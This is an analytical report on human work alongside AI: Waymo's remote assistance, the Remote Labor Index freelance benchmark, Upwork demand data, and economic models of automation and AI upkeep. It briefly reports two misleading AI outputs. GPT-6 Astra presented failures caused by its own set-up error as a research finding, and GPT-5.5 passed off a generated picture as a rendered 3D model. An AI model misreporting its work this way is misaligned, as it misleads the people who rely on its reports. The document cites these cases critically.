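- **Liability.** After a crash, Waymo's senior team collects photographs, police reports and sensor logs, and arranges towing. Another driver can cause the crash, so a perfect record wouldn't end this work.

Software could take over parts of these jobs too. A voice assistant might wake a sleeping passenger, for example, but someone would still have to go to a passenger who doesn't wake up.

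### What regulators require

In March 2026 the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of it (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Missy Cummings, who directs a centre at George Mason University, had already called for regulation after the blackout (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). In July San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a proposal in Congress on how driverless cars deal with emergency services (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026).

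California has gone further. Zoox says it trains its remote staff to meet a DMV rule. The Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report every stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it isn't always possible to tell whether the help was necessary without an expert reviewing each stop. It also treats the reports as confidential, but made an exception by releasing the blackout figures. A state law, AB 1777, covers companies' dealings with emergency services, including orders to keep cars away from a scene. KQED (2026) reports a further bill on coordination between companies and emergency services.

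San Francisco has little power over the driverless taxis on its streets. It has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and to publish the data on stops. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, although the two numbers it had published two weeks earlier give a rough figure. Rules like those the city wants would keep more people on duty than companies need in an average hour, however good the software becomes.

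### Work per ride and work in total

Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or just under two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The assistants spend some of that time waiting for requests. The time per ride will probably keep falling as the software improves and a larger fleet spreads spare staff over more rides. It is unlikely to reach zero while companies need someone to respond to the police.

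Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. It could run 20,000 cars with a total of 70 assistants on duty only if the help each car needs fell by 85 per cent from February's level. The table uses a more optimistic tenfold fall, and a guess of 20 minutes a day per car for cleaning and handling at the depot.

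| Eight-hour shifts a day | 3,000 cars | 20,000 cars, same help per car | 20,000 cars, a tenth of the help per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants | 210 | 1,400 | 140 |
| Depot workers | 125 | 833 | 833 |
| Total | 335 | 2,233 | 973 |

In the last column, Waymo needs fewer remote assistants than it had in February but nearly three times as many workers overall. If rides grow as fast as the fleet, work per ride still falls by more than half. Most of the remaining work is at the depot, and better driving software does little to reduce it.

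At February's mileage and an average speed of 15 miles an hour, human drivers would need about 32,000 eight-hour shifts a day to drive 20,000 cars. The table leaves out mechanics, support staff and the crews who fetch cars, but even if they tripled the table's total, it would still be less than a tenth of the drivers' work.

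## Freelance projects and the Remote Labor Index

Freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, take on jobs that are rarely alike, such as redrawing an engagement ring or animating an advertisement. Their clients know they are hiring people, so this isn't ghost work, but it is a good place to measure the gap between people and software because researchers have tested how often AI agents can finish such projects without help. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them in October 2025 and about 21 per cent a year later.

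### How the test works

The Remote Labor Index is a collection of 240 projects that people had already done, nearly all of them as paid work. A team from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data firm Scale AI assembled it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The team recruited 358 freelancers through advertisements on Upwork, where they had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours each. It bought old projects from them for an average of $41 each and added some work it found elsewhere online.

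Each project consists of the client's brief, the files that came with it and the work the professional delivered. The 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Together they took more than 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. Half took 11.5 hours or less, but a few took over 100, which raises the average to 29. Half cost $200 or less.

The Remote Labor Index excludes work that a stranger could not repeat or judge from files. It leaves out tutoring because it requires talking to a client, project management because it requires a team, and back-end programming because it produces nothing to look at in a web browser.

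To test an agent:

1. The agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version of the work.
2. Three people separately compare it with the professional's version, taking up to 20 minutes each.
3. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the job they had ordered, and writes down why.
4. The majority verdict counts.

The automation rate is the share of projects where the judges find the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The team first tried rubrics, like the ones tax experts write to train AI models. But a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish, so the judges give a single overall verdict.

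In the first round, the judges agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because they failed almost every project. Two judges who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves, and they suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

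### A ring with a new stone

One client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone. The freelancer had to use a photograph and a table of measurements to make a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, made a much better ring than earlier models had. But the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded, and a client would not have accepted the ring as finished work. The brief did not explain how to shape a prong, which a jewellery designer knows without being told. Gray and Suri's cases are hard because they depend on this kind of tacit knowledge.

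An agent's failed work can still be useful. A designer could perhaps have fixed the prongs in much less time than it takes to model a whole ring. The index measures only how often clients could do without the freelancer altogether, which is a stricter test than whether AI could save the freelancer time.

Other failures were worse. A client who was redoing a bathroom wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the new design, rendered from a 3D model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was bare and misshapen. In about 400 evaluations from the first round, 46 per cent of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete, 18 per cent had corrupted or unusable files and 15 per cent were inconsistent. Some had several of these faults. One video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Many of the early failures, such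 as empty files, had little to do with context or judgement, and better software could be expected to remove them.

### From 2.5 to 21 per cent

| Published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

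The last column is calculated from the rates. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of 240 projects, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技. If the model had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 per cent.

The newest figures, from the leaderboard of Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, are 20.83 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92 per cent for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 therefore leads GPT-6 Astra by one project. With 240 projects, a score near 20 per cent has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the order at the top could easily be due to chance, but the rise since 2025 is much too large for chance to explain.

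Better models and better equipment both contributed to the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where a project needed it, a powerful graphics processor. The budget for running the model was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

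Equipment alone can change a model's score. In the first round, GPT-5 passed 1.7 per cent of projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8 per cent when it operated a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. But Claude Opus 4.5 had much of the improved equipment and still scored only about 4 per cent. In July, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran inside the same program with the same time limit, and Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects, though on a bigger budget. Most of the rise probably came from better models, but the published results don't separate their effect from that of better equipment.

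If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 limit, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), while the original clients paid about $600 on average. The real cost was lower because the center set the limit so that few projects would reach it.

### Why people still do the judging

Judging one agent takes about 137 hours of human work, because three people each spend an average of 11.4 minutes per project on 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an agent that opened both versions in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's.

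The center tuned the judge on four older agents, adjusting a single threshold until the judge passed about as many of their deliverables as human graders had. It then tested the judge on two newer models.

| | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. But it passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

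Tuning a threshold controls how many deliverables pass, but not which ones. The newer models' work was probably correct less often than its appearance suggested, so more of it cleared a threshold tuned on cruder work. This is drift, because the cases changed after the tuning. The statistical correction for machine labels would not make this judge worth using either. Its errors on GPT-5.5 have a variance of at least 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the human verdicts, so a researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring it and having people judge a sample.

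Judging the work was hard because it required the same skill with professional software that the agents lacked. To discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was a fake, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes inside it. The critic that reviewed the agents' work had the same weakness as the automated judge, and people still rejected 84 per cent of what Fable 5 delivered after the critic's reviews.

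Scale AI sells human data work and runs the manual judging, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people must judge the work. But the center published the automated judge's results alongside the human ones, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GDPval, its test of professional tasks. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

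If checking is the work that stays with people, they will have much less to do. Even with three judges for each project, judging one agent took 137 hours, about 2 per cent of the 6,000 hours that the original projects took. A client would need longer than one judge to check the work, because the judges could compare it with the professional's version, and a client who hires only an agent has no such version.

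### Long jobs are not the hard ones

Some researchers summarise what a model can do by its time horizon, the length of the human task it can complete reliably. This measure relies on the assumption that jobs which take people longer are harder for AI. The assumption works well in programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails on the Remote Labor Index, where an agent's success rate did not fall as projects took people more hours and, if anything, rose slightly.

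The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten projects that the team has made public and found that the long hours went mostly into fiddly details. Modelling a set of earbuds and animating its features took 60 hours, and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a specified set of instruments took 30. Software can work through details like these in less time.

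Suppose a client gives 100 average projects to an agent first, and it succeeds on 20. Checking all 100 deliverables at 11.4 minutes each takes 19 hours. Freelancers then spend 2,320 hours on the other 80 projects, at 29 hours each. The total is 2,339 hours instead of 2,900, a saving of 19 per cent. If agents could do only the short jobs, they would save far less time at the same success rate.

### What a high score would leave out

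Brand and Burnham object that a high score on the index would not mean that AI could replace a whole occupation. Each project comes with a complete brief and only the files it needs, and the agent delivers its work once. Real clients change their minds, forget to mention things and ask for another version. An employee also has to know the company's policies and find the right file among hundreds of irrelevant ones. They expect that if agents did very well on the index, people would spend less time producing the work and more time planning it, handing it over and checking the results, as programmers have begun to do.

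The objection is sound. The team asked freelancers for briefs that contained enough information to finish the job, which removed much of the context that Gray and Suri think is hardest to automate. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. But the objection is weaker for freelancing than for office jobs, because freelancers also often start with little more than a brief.

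The index is also harder for models because the judges have to be able to see or hear the result, so its projects lean towards images, video and sound, where models have been weaker than in text. In February 2026, when the best score on the index was 4 per cent, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74 per cent of the tasks in GDPval, which are mostly research and writing. A score of 21 per cent on the index is therefore a poor guide to the position of writers or analysts, who probably face much stronger competition.

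Epoch AI has since tested agents on work that kept its context. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the organisation gave agents its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and scored the results by the standards it applies to staff. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

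One of the mistakes shows what judgement adds. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

The 65 per cent figure also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 now gets it right on the first try most of the time. Epoch's staff have partly automated that step of their own work. Someone still has to fix a deliverable that meets 65 per cent of the requirements, but a company can hand the task over to the software once it reliably meets them all. A steady improvement in quality may therefore change little for a long time and then remove a whole task at once.

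Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably need general skills like a person's, and could then learn new jobs too. This bears on the claim that closing one gap opens another. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people learned work that calculators could not do. The index can't settle whether AI would be different, because it contains only projects that already exist. The rise to 21 per cent is slight evidence for the argument, since general-purpose models achieved it across many fields. The evidence would be stronger if agents did equally well on kinds of work that appeared after their training.

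### What has happened to paid work

Clients can stop hiring freelancers before an agent can finish a whole project. For example, someone who writes product descriptions with a chatbot never posts the job. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Upwork said that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). At least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost less than $500.

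The same article reports counts by the data firm Vollna, which analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, by 32 per cent in writing, 27 per cent in IT and networking and 20 per cent in translation. In the first half of 2026 the whole market fell by 19.1 per cent and entry-level projects by 29.3 per cent. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, since a weak economy or a move to other platforms would also reduce postings. But writing jobs fell in a year when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the index's projects. Low scores on the index don't mean that freelancers are safe in fields it hardly covers, or when their clients will accept less than professional work.

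A more careful study, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), separates the effect of AI from general economic conditions. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. They gave each kind of work an exposure score, the share of its tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time without loss of quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They then compared how demand for more and less exposed work changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A recession that hit all freelancers equally would not affect this comparison.

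Contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7.0 per cent relative to unexposed work, and by 9.6 per cent in the last four quarters. These falls are far smaller than the fall in postings, partly because they measure only the difference between kinds of work. The sample also leaves out people who had closed their accounts by March 2026, so it probably understates the loss.

Siddiq and Zhang also asked what clients now look for. For each quarter, they predicted a freelancer's contracts from four things a client can see: the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and price. To measure how much each one mattered, they added it to every combination of the others and averaged the change in the prediction. For example, if credentials raise a prediction by 0.6 when added before price and by 0.2 when added after it, their contribution is 0.4.

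In the most exposed work, the combined importance of description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8 per cent, while that of price rose by 1.1 per cent. Some of the fall is automatic, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand, which also fell. The rise in the importance of price is more telling because it went against that trend. Siddiq and Zhang also found that work moved towards cheaper freelancers and that a strong profile became less of an advantage. They think clients choose on price because they expect AI to make everyone's work more alike. Their data can't rule out other explanations, and for everything except reputation they had to use 2026 profiles for every earlier year.

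Upwork is more optimistic. In July, Upwork (2026) announced that AI was raising the value of work that depends on judgement while putting pressure on execution, based on a survey of 2,400 skilled US workers and its own marketplace data. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* (2025) called the replacement of freelancers "real, but limited and transitional", and Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported Upwork's finding that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work. Upwork earns money when clients hire people through it, so it has an interest in reassuring freelancers and investors. That interest also makes its admission about small contracts more credible.

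The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a category such as writing includes both cheap product descriptions and expensive strategy work. But if clients were paying more for judgement across a whole category, a freelancer's track record should have become more important to them, and in the most exposed work it became less important.

The latest evidence comes from a study that OpenAI and Upwork published together in November 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* emphasizes that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an account of the study on the Indian business site Makhana Mornings, compares AI-related postings with others in the same kind of work and the same month. The AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher, but hourly rates only 1.5 per cent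 higher. AI-related hourly contracts also took about 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days. These are associations, and both companies benefit if freelancers see AI as an opportunity.

The 1.5 per cent is far below the premium of more than 40 per cent an hour that Upwork had advertised for AI-related work in 2025. The two figures measure pay differently, one as earnings and the other as rates in advertisements, but most of the older premium probably reflected higher pay in fields such as programming. Upwork's figure compared all freelancers doing AI-related work with all the others, and AI work is concentrated in those fields.

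Gray and Suri would predict new work with more hours per project, but that work has to make up for the projects that have gone. Suppose Vollna's 19.1 per cent fall in postings also applies to paid projects, and no project was AI-related before the fall. If AI-related projects take 41 per cent more hours than the rest, about 58 per cent of the remaining projects would have to be AI-related to keep freelancers' total hours the same.

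## Economic reasons why people are kept on

Companies sometimes keep people in work that software could do because the people are cheaper. Economists have built formal models of when this saves money and how long it will last. These models are relevant to Gray and Suri's claim that the gap between what software and people can do may never close. Even if engineers knew how to close it, companies might keep paying people if that cost less.

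### The price of the last few per cent

AI systems become more accurate with more data, more computing and larger models, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a company therefore keeps improving a system only as long as the next improvement saves more in wages than it costs, and people do the rest of the work.

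Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on staff who do one task. The system costs in this table are invented, but they rise steeply towards the end, as Li and colleagues found.

| Share of the work software does | Cost of the system | Wages still paid | Total for one company | Total per company if 50 share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 75% | $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | $25,200 |
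| 90% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,400 |
| 97% | $50,000 | $3,000 | $53,000 | $4,000 |
| 100% | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $2,400 |

A company that pays for the whole system itself does best to automate only 90 per cent of the work, but if 50 companies split the cost, each does best to automate all of it.

Li and colleagues estimate how much work a system saves at a given accuracy by measuring how much uncertainty it removes. For example, a radiologist deciding whether a scan is normal starts with two possible answers. The software makes one more likely, and the radiologist resolves the remaining uncertainty.

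share of work saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty after the software) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job tolerates)

With two equally likely answers, the initial uncertainty is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If the job tolerates 0.10 and the software leaves 0.25, the software saves 0.44 ÷ 0.59, or about 75 per cent of the work. This assumes that a person's time falls in proportion to the reduction in uncertainty, which Li and colleagues support with psychology experiments on reaction and reading times. The calculation probably overstates the saving in jobs where a reviewer has to open the file and understand the case however good the software's suggestion is.

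Researchers measured how much data and computing greater accuracy required by training an image-recognition model with different amounts of each. When the model had to choose between two categories, a small version saved 80 per cent of the work. A version with four times the data and 100 times the training computation saved 91 per cent. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

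Li and colleagues then applied these costs to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations, such as inspecting luggage. They asked 3,778 people, recruited through Prolific, how often workers make mistakes at these tasks. If every company built its own system, automation would be worth its cost only for work that accounts for 10.8 per cent of the wages spent on these tasks. Of this, 8.4 points come from tasks that people and software would share and 2.4 points from tasks that software would do alone. Over 99.99 per cent of companies would automate nothing, mostly because they are too small to recover the cost.

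The result reverses when companies share systems. If each industry group used one system per task, software would do 96.7 per cent of the work, measured by wages. Where a group left part of a task to people, software would do 93.4 per cent of that task on average. With one system for the whole economy, software would do 99.6 per cent of the work, nearly all of it in fully automated tasks.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not merely a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for companies that each build their own system. But AI companies sell the same models to thousands of customers, so the case where companies share a system is closer to how the market works, and in that case people keep very little of the work. That case is an upper limit on automation, because companies that inspect the same product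 may have different standards, and adapting a shared system to each of them costs money.

The estimates also cover only visual tasks, which account for less than 4 per cent of all US pay. Airport security screeners could hand over 24 per cent of their working time to machines, while zoologists, who may have to tell apart more than 250 species, could hand over about 6 per cent. The survey dates from late 2023, and Li and colleagues assume that no new tasks appear.

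Companies can also keep people on because of risk. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a company that adds an allowance for errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation to the cost of using software, and a similar allowance to the cost of using a person. The company then gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper. People and software share a task only if they cost the same or if something forces the company to share it, such as the EU rule that a platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. In this model, a company that keeps people because errors are costly could stop using them all at once when the software becomes reliable enough.

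### A formula for upkeep

Even a finished system needs upkeep because of drift. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue from this that human work on AI will never end. Three of the four work for micro1, a company that sells human data for training AI. According to micro1's page for the paper, Ali Ansari is the company's founder and chief executive, Mark Esposito is its chief economist and Ava Fitoussy is a member of its technical staff. The fourth, Liu Zhang, is at Harvard, where Esposito is also affiliated. Micro1 gains if buyers and investors believe that demand for human data will last. This financial interest doesn't make the mathematics wrong, and anyone can check it.

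The model divides the workforce into people who produce ordinary goods and services and people who maintain AI by testing it, writing rubrics, handling exceptions and updating it. AI capability decays for three reasons: a new software version breaks something that worked, users start asking for different things, or a company changes its standards. The formula uses four numbers:

- g, the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 per cent
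- d, the share of capability that decays each year
- a, the share of income that goes to capital instead of labour
- r, the interest rate.

Let S be the number of upkeep workers, P the number of production workers and Y the economy's yearly output. The long-run share of people in upkeep follows in five steps:

1. Capability settles where rebuilding matches decay. If each upkeep worker adds one unit a year, then S = d × k, so capability k is S ÷ d.
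2. One more unit of capability raises yearly output by gY ÷ k. This gain decays at rate d, and money counts for less the later it comes, so the unit's total value is gY ÷ (k(r + d)).
3. Replacing k with S ÷ d gives the value of one upkeep worker: gdY ÷ (S(r + d)).
4. One more production worker adds (1 − a)Y ÷ P. People move to whichever work pays better until the two values are equal, which happens when S ÷ P = gd ÷ ((1 − a)(r + d)).
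5. As a share of the whole workforce, upkeep workers are therefore s = gd ÷ (gd + (1 − a)(r + d)).

If g = 0.05, d = 0.3, a = 1/3 and r = 0.05, then gd is 0.015 and (1 − a)(r + d) is about 0.233, so s is 0.015 ÷ 0.248, or 6 per cent. In a workforce of 160 million, roughly that of the United States, this would be nearly 10 million people. Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors, but the comparison is rough because ordinary employees who test and correct their company's AI also count as upkeep workers.

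The decay rate of 0.3 is slightly higher than Ansari and colleagues assume. They drew 200,000 random combinations of decay rates between 0.08 and 0.25 and values of g between 0.02 and 0.08, and got an average share of 5.85 per cent. They chose these ranges rather than measuring them, so the average mostly reflects that choice. The table gives the share for several values, with a and r as before.

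| | 8% of capability decays a year | 25% decays | All of it decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.02 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| g = 0.05 | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| g = 0.08 | 6.9% | 9.1% | 10.3% |

The share depends much less on the speed of drift than on g, the value of extra capability, which is harder to measure. Raising the decay rate from 8 to 100 per cent a year increases the share by only about half.

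The formula also leaves out how productive upkeep workers are. If a new tool let each of them do ten times as much, the share would not change, and the economy would have ten times as much AI capability. This is because the formula assumes that more capability is always worth having, much as Gray assumed in 2015 that people would always want more from their machines. In content moderation, however, Meta and TikTok cut the number of reviewers when language models made reviewing cheaper.

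### If machines can do the upkeep

In step 1, only people rebuild capability, so the model has human upkeep work for as long as anything decays. Ansari (2026), in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*, states a similar assumption openly: that AI cannot teach itself "at the frontier" without human data. (His forecast is that spending on human data has a "non-zero probability" of passing $1 trillion a year, which almost no outcome could contradict.)

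A small change to the model shows how much depends on this assumption. The calculation is original and does not come from Ansari and colleagues. Let machines do as much upkeep as a share B of the workforce would do. Capability then depends on s + B instead of s alone, and people earn the same in both kinds of work when:

(s + B) ÷ (1 − s) = R, where R = gd ÷ ((1 − a)(r + d))

Solving for s gives:

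s = (R − B) ÷ (1 + R)

With the same numbers as before, R is about 0.064.

| Machine upkeep, as a share of the workforce (B) | Share of people in upkeep (s) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% |
| 2% | 4.2% |
| 4% | 2.3% |
| 6.4% or more | 0% |

Once machines do upkeep equivalent to 6.4 per cent of the workforce's labour, people do none of it. Capability still decays as fast as before, but machines rebuild enough of it that a person is worth more in ordinary production. Drift therefore always creates upkeep work, but people won't necessarily do it.

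Models already do some of the upkeep, such as comparing chatbot answers, marking work against rubrics and labeling posts under new moderation rules. Nobody has measured how much human effort this equals. Bad machine upkeep can be worse than none, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index showed.

The calculation also assumes that an hour of machine upkeep can always replace some amount of human upkeep. If part of the work, such as deciding what a company's standards should be, needs a person, the human share never reaches zero. It could still be far below 6 per cent, because a few people can set standards that machines apply to everything.

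### New tasks and how long they last

Tubaro and colleagues describe Gray and Suri's paradox as the "incessant creation of residual human tasks". How much work this provides depends on how long each task stays with people:

kinds of task in human hands = new kinds per year × years until software takes them over

If 100 new kinds of task appear each year and each lasts five years, people have 500 kinds of task at any time. If each lasts three months, they have 25. To get back to 500, 2,000 new kinds would have to appear each year.

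In his essay on human data, Ansari describes a loop in which new work becomes repeatable, machines take it over and people move on to newer work. "This loop is permanent," he writes. Even if he is right, the loop could employ fewer people each time. Short-lived tasks are also bad for workers, because someone who spends six weeks learning a task that lasts three months has only seven weeks left to earn from it.

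There is little evidence on how long people keep doing a task before it is automated. Programs overtook people at recognising objects in photographs within about 12 years of Mechanical Turk's opening, and xAI cut generalist jobs three years after OpenAI published its ranking method. Two examples are too few to show that the time is getting shorter, and xAI still employed some generalists after the cuts.

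Ansari and colleagues include new tasks in a fuller version of their model. In this version, upkeep workers move from established kinds of task, where more effort adds little, to new ones, where it adds a lot. Pay is highest where the work is valuable and few people can do it, which fits the pay gap between people who label pictures and lawyers who train models. They also propose testing whether new kinds of task appear in clusters after AI companies release better models, but they have not yet run the test.

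The speed of automation matters just as much in work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reprints the abstract of their paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In the paper, machines take over simple tasks first and then more complex ones. If this happens slowly enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise for ever. This result can fail if people can only do tasks up to a certain complexity. Gray and Suri's version, in which people keep thinking of new applications, therefore depends on people having an advantage at the new tasks as well as on an endless supply of them.

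### Tasks that hang together

The discussion so far has treated each task separately, as if its automation depended only on the task itself. In real jobs, tasks are linked, and these links can speed up automation or slow it down.

In Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last one. Suppose, with invented times, that checking a report takes 20 minutes:

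- AI drafts an acceptable report 90 per cent of the time and tries again after a failure, so the average checking time is 20 ÷ 0.9, or 22 minutes.
- The data scientist can do the analysis in 15 minutes. AI gets the analysis right 95 per cent of the time, but checking it separately would take about 21 minutes, so on its own the analysis should stay with the person.
- If AI does both steps and the person checks only the report, the average is 20 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95), or 23 minutes. Keeping the analysis with the person takes 37 minutes in total.

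AI can take over a step that a person does more cheaply when handing the work back and forth costs more than an occasional failure. Many of the small steps that people still do between automated ones could be automated this way, even if software never becomes the better choice for those steps alone. This only works if the person can spot a bad analysis from the finished report. GPT-6 Astra presented its own set-up error as a finding, which suggests that this is sometimes hard.

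Demirer and colleagues tested the chaining idea on lists of job tasks and business processes, using data on which tasks people already give to Anthropic's models. Tasks that AI does tend to sit next to each other, and AI does the same kind of step more often when it also does the neighbouring steps. These patterns fit the chaining model but don't prove that chaining causes them, since neighbouring tasks also tend to be alike. For most occupations, a language model also had to put the tasks in order.

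When the tasks in a job depend on each other, automating some of them can also make the worker more valuable at the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs where the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a worker does each of five tasks at 90 per cent of the best possible quality, the quality of the result is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If machines then do four of the tasks at 99 per cent, it rises to 86 per cent. Improving the fifth task by one point now adds 0.96 points to the result instead of 0.66, and the worker has far more time to spend on it. Pay can therefore rise while machines take over most of a job, but the benefit ends when they take over the fifth task too.

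Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a job still needs a person as long as one of its core tasks does. If each job has five core tasks and machines take over tasks at random, 97 per cent of jobs still need someone when machines can do half of all tasks, 41 per cent when they can do 90 per cent, and 5 per cent when they can do 99 per cent. Jobs would survive for a long time and then disappear quickly. In their model, total pay can shrink while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

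However, employers can reorganize jobs. If five people each have one task left that needs a person, and it fills a fifth of their day, the employer can give all five tasks to one of them. Demirer and colleagues expect companies to do this in the long run, although reorganizing also has costs.

Linked tasks slowed automation in the telephone industry. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system and took decades to replace its operators with automatic switches. The operators' work affected much of the rest of the business, so AT&T could not simply swap a machine for a person. Even after the company had adapted, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. Its use spread as the technology improved and the areas it served grew.

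### When computing power is the limit

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks what happens at the end of this process. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He discloses that he sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which sells AI models.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, design and customer support may be supplementary.

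Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually be used for all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Suppose machines produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. Computing power would keep doubling while the number of people stayed about the same. Soon more energy would be useless without more deliveries, so companies would gain most by using their next computers for deliveries. In Restrepo's model, people can still earn a wage, but their part of the work can't stay a fixed size while the economy grows around it. This is a reply to the common objection that people will always keep the work they are relatively best at.

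People may keep some supplementary work, but for limited pay. If it takes $8 of computing to reproduce an hour of someone's work, an employer has no reason to pay more than $8 for that hour. Gray and Suri give a different reason for people staying. In this case, software could do the job, but the computing power is more valuable when used elsewhere. By the test set out earlier, there would be no gap; people would simply be cheaper than the machine. Low-paid piecework could last for some time on those terms.

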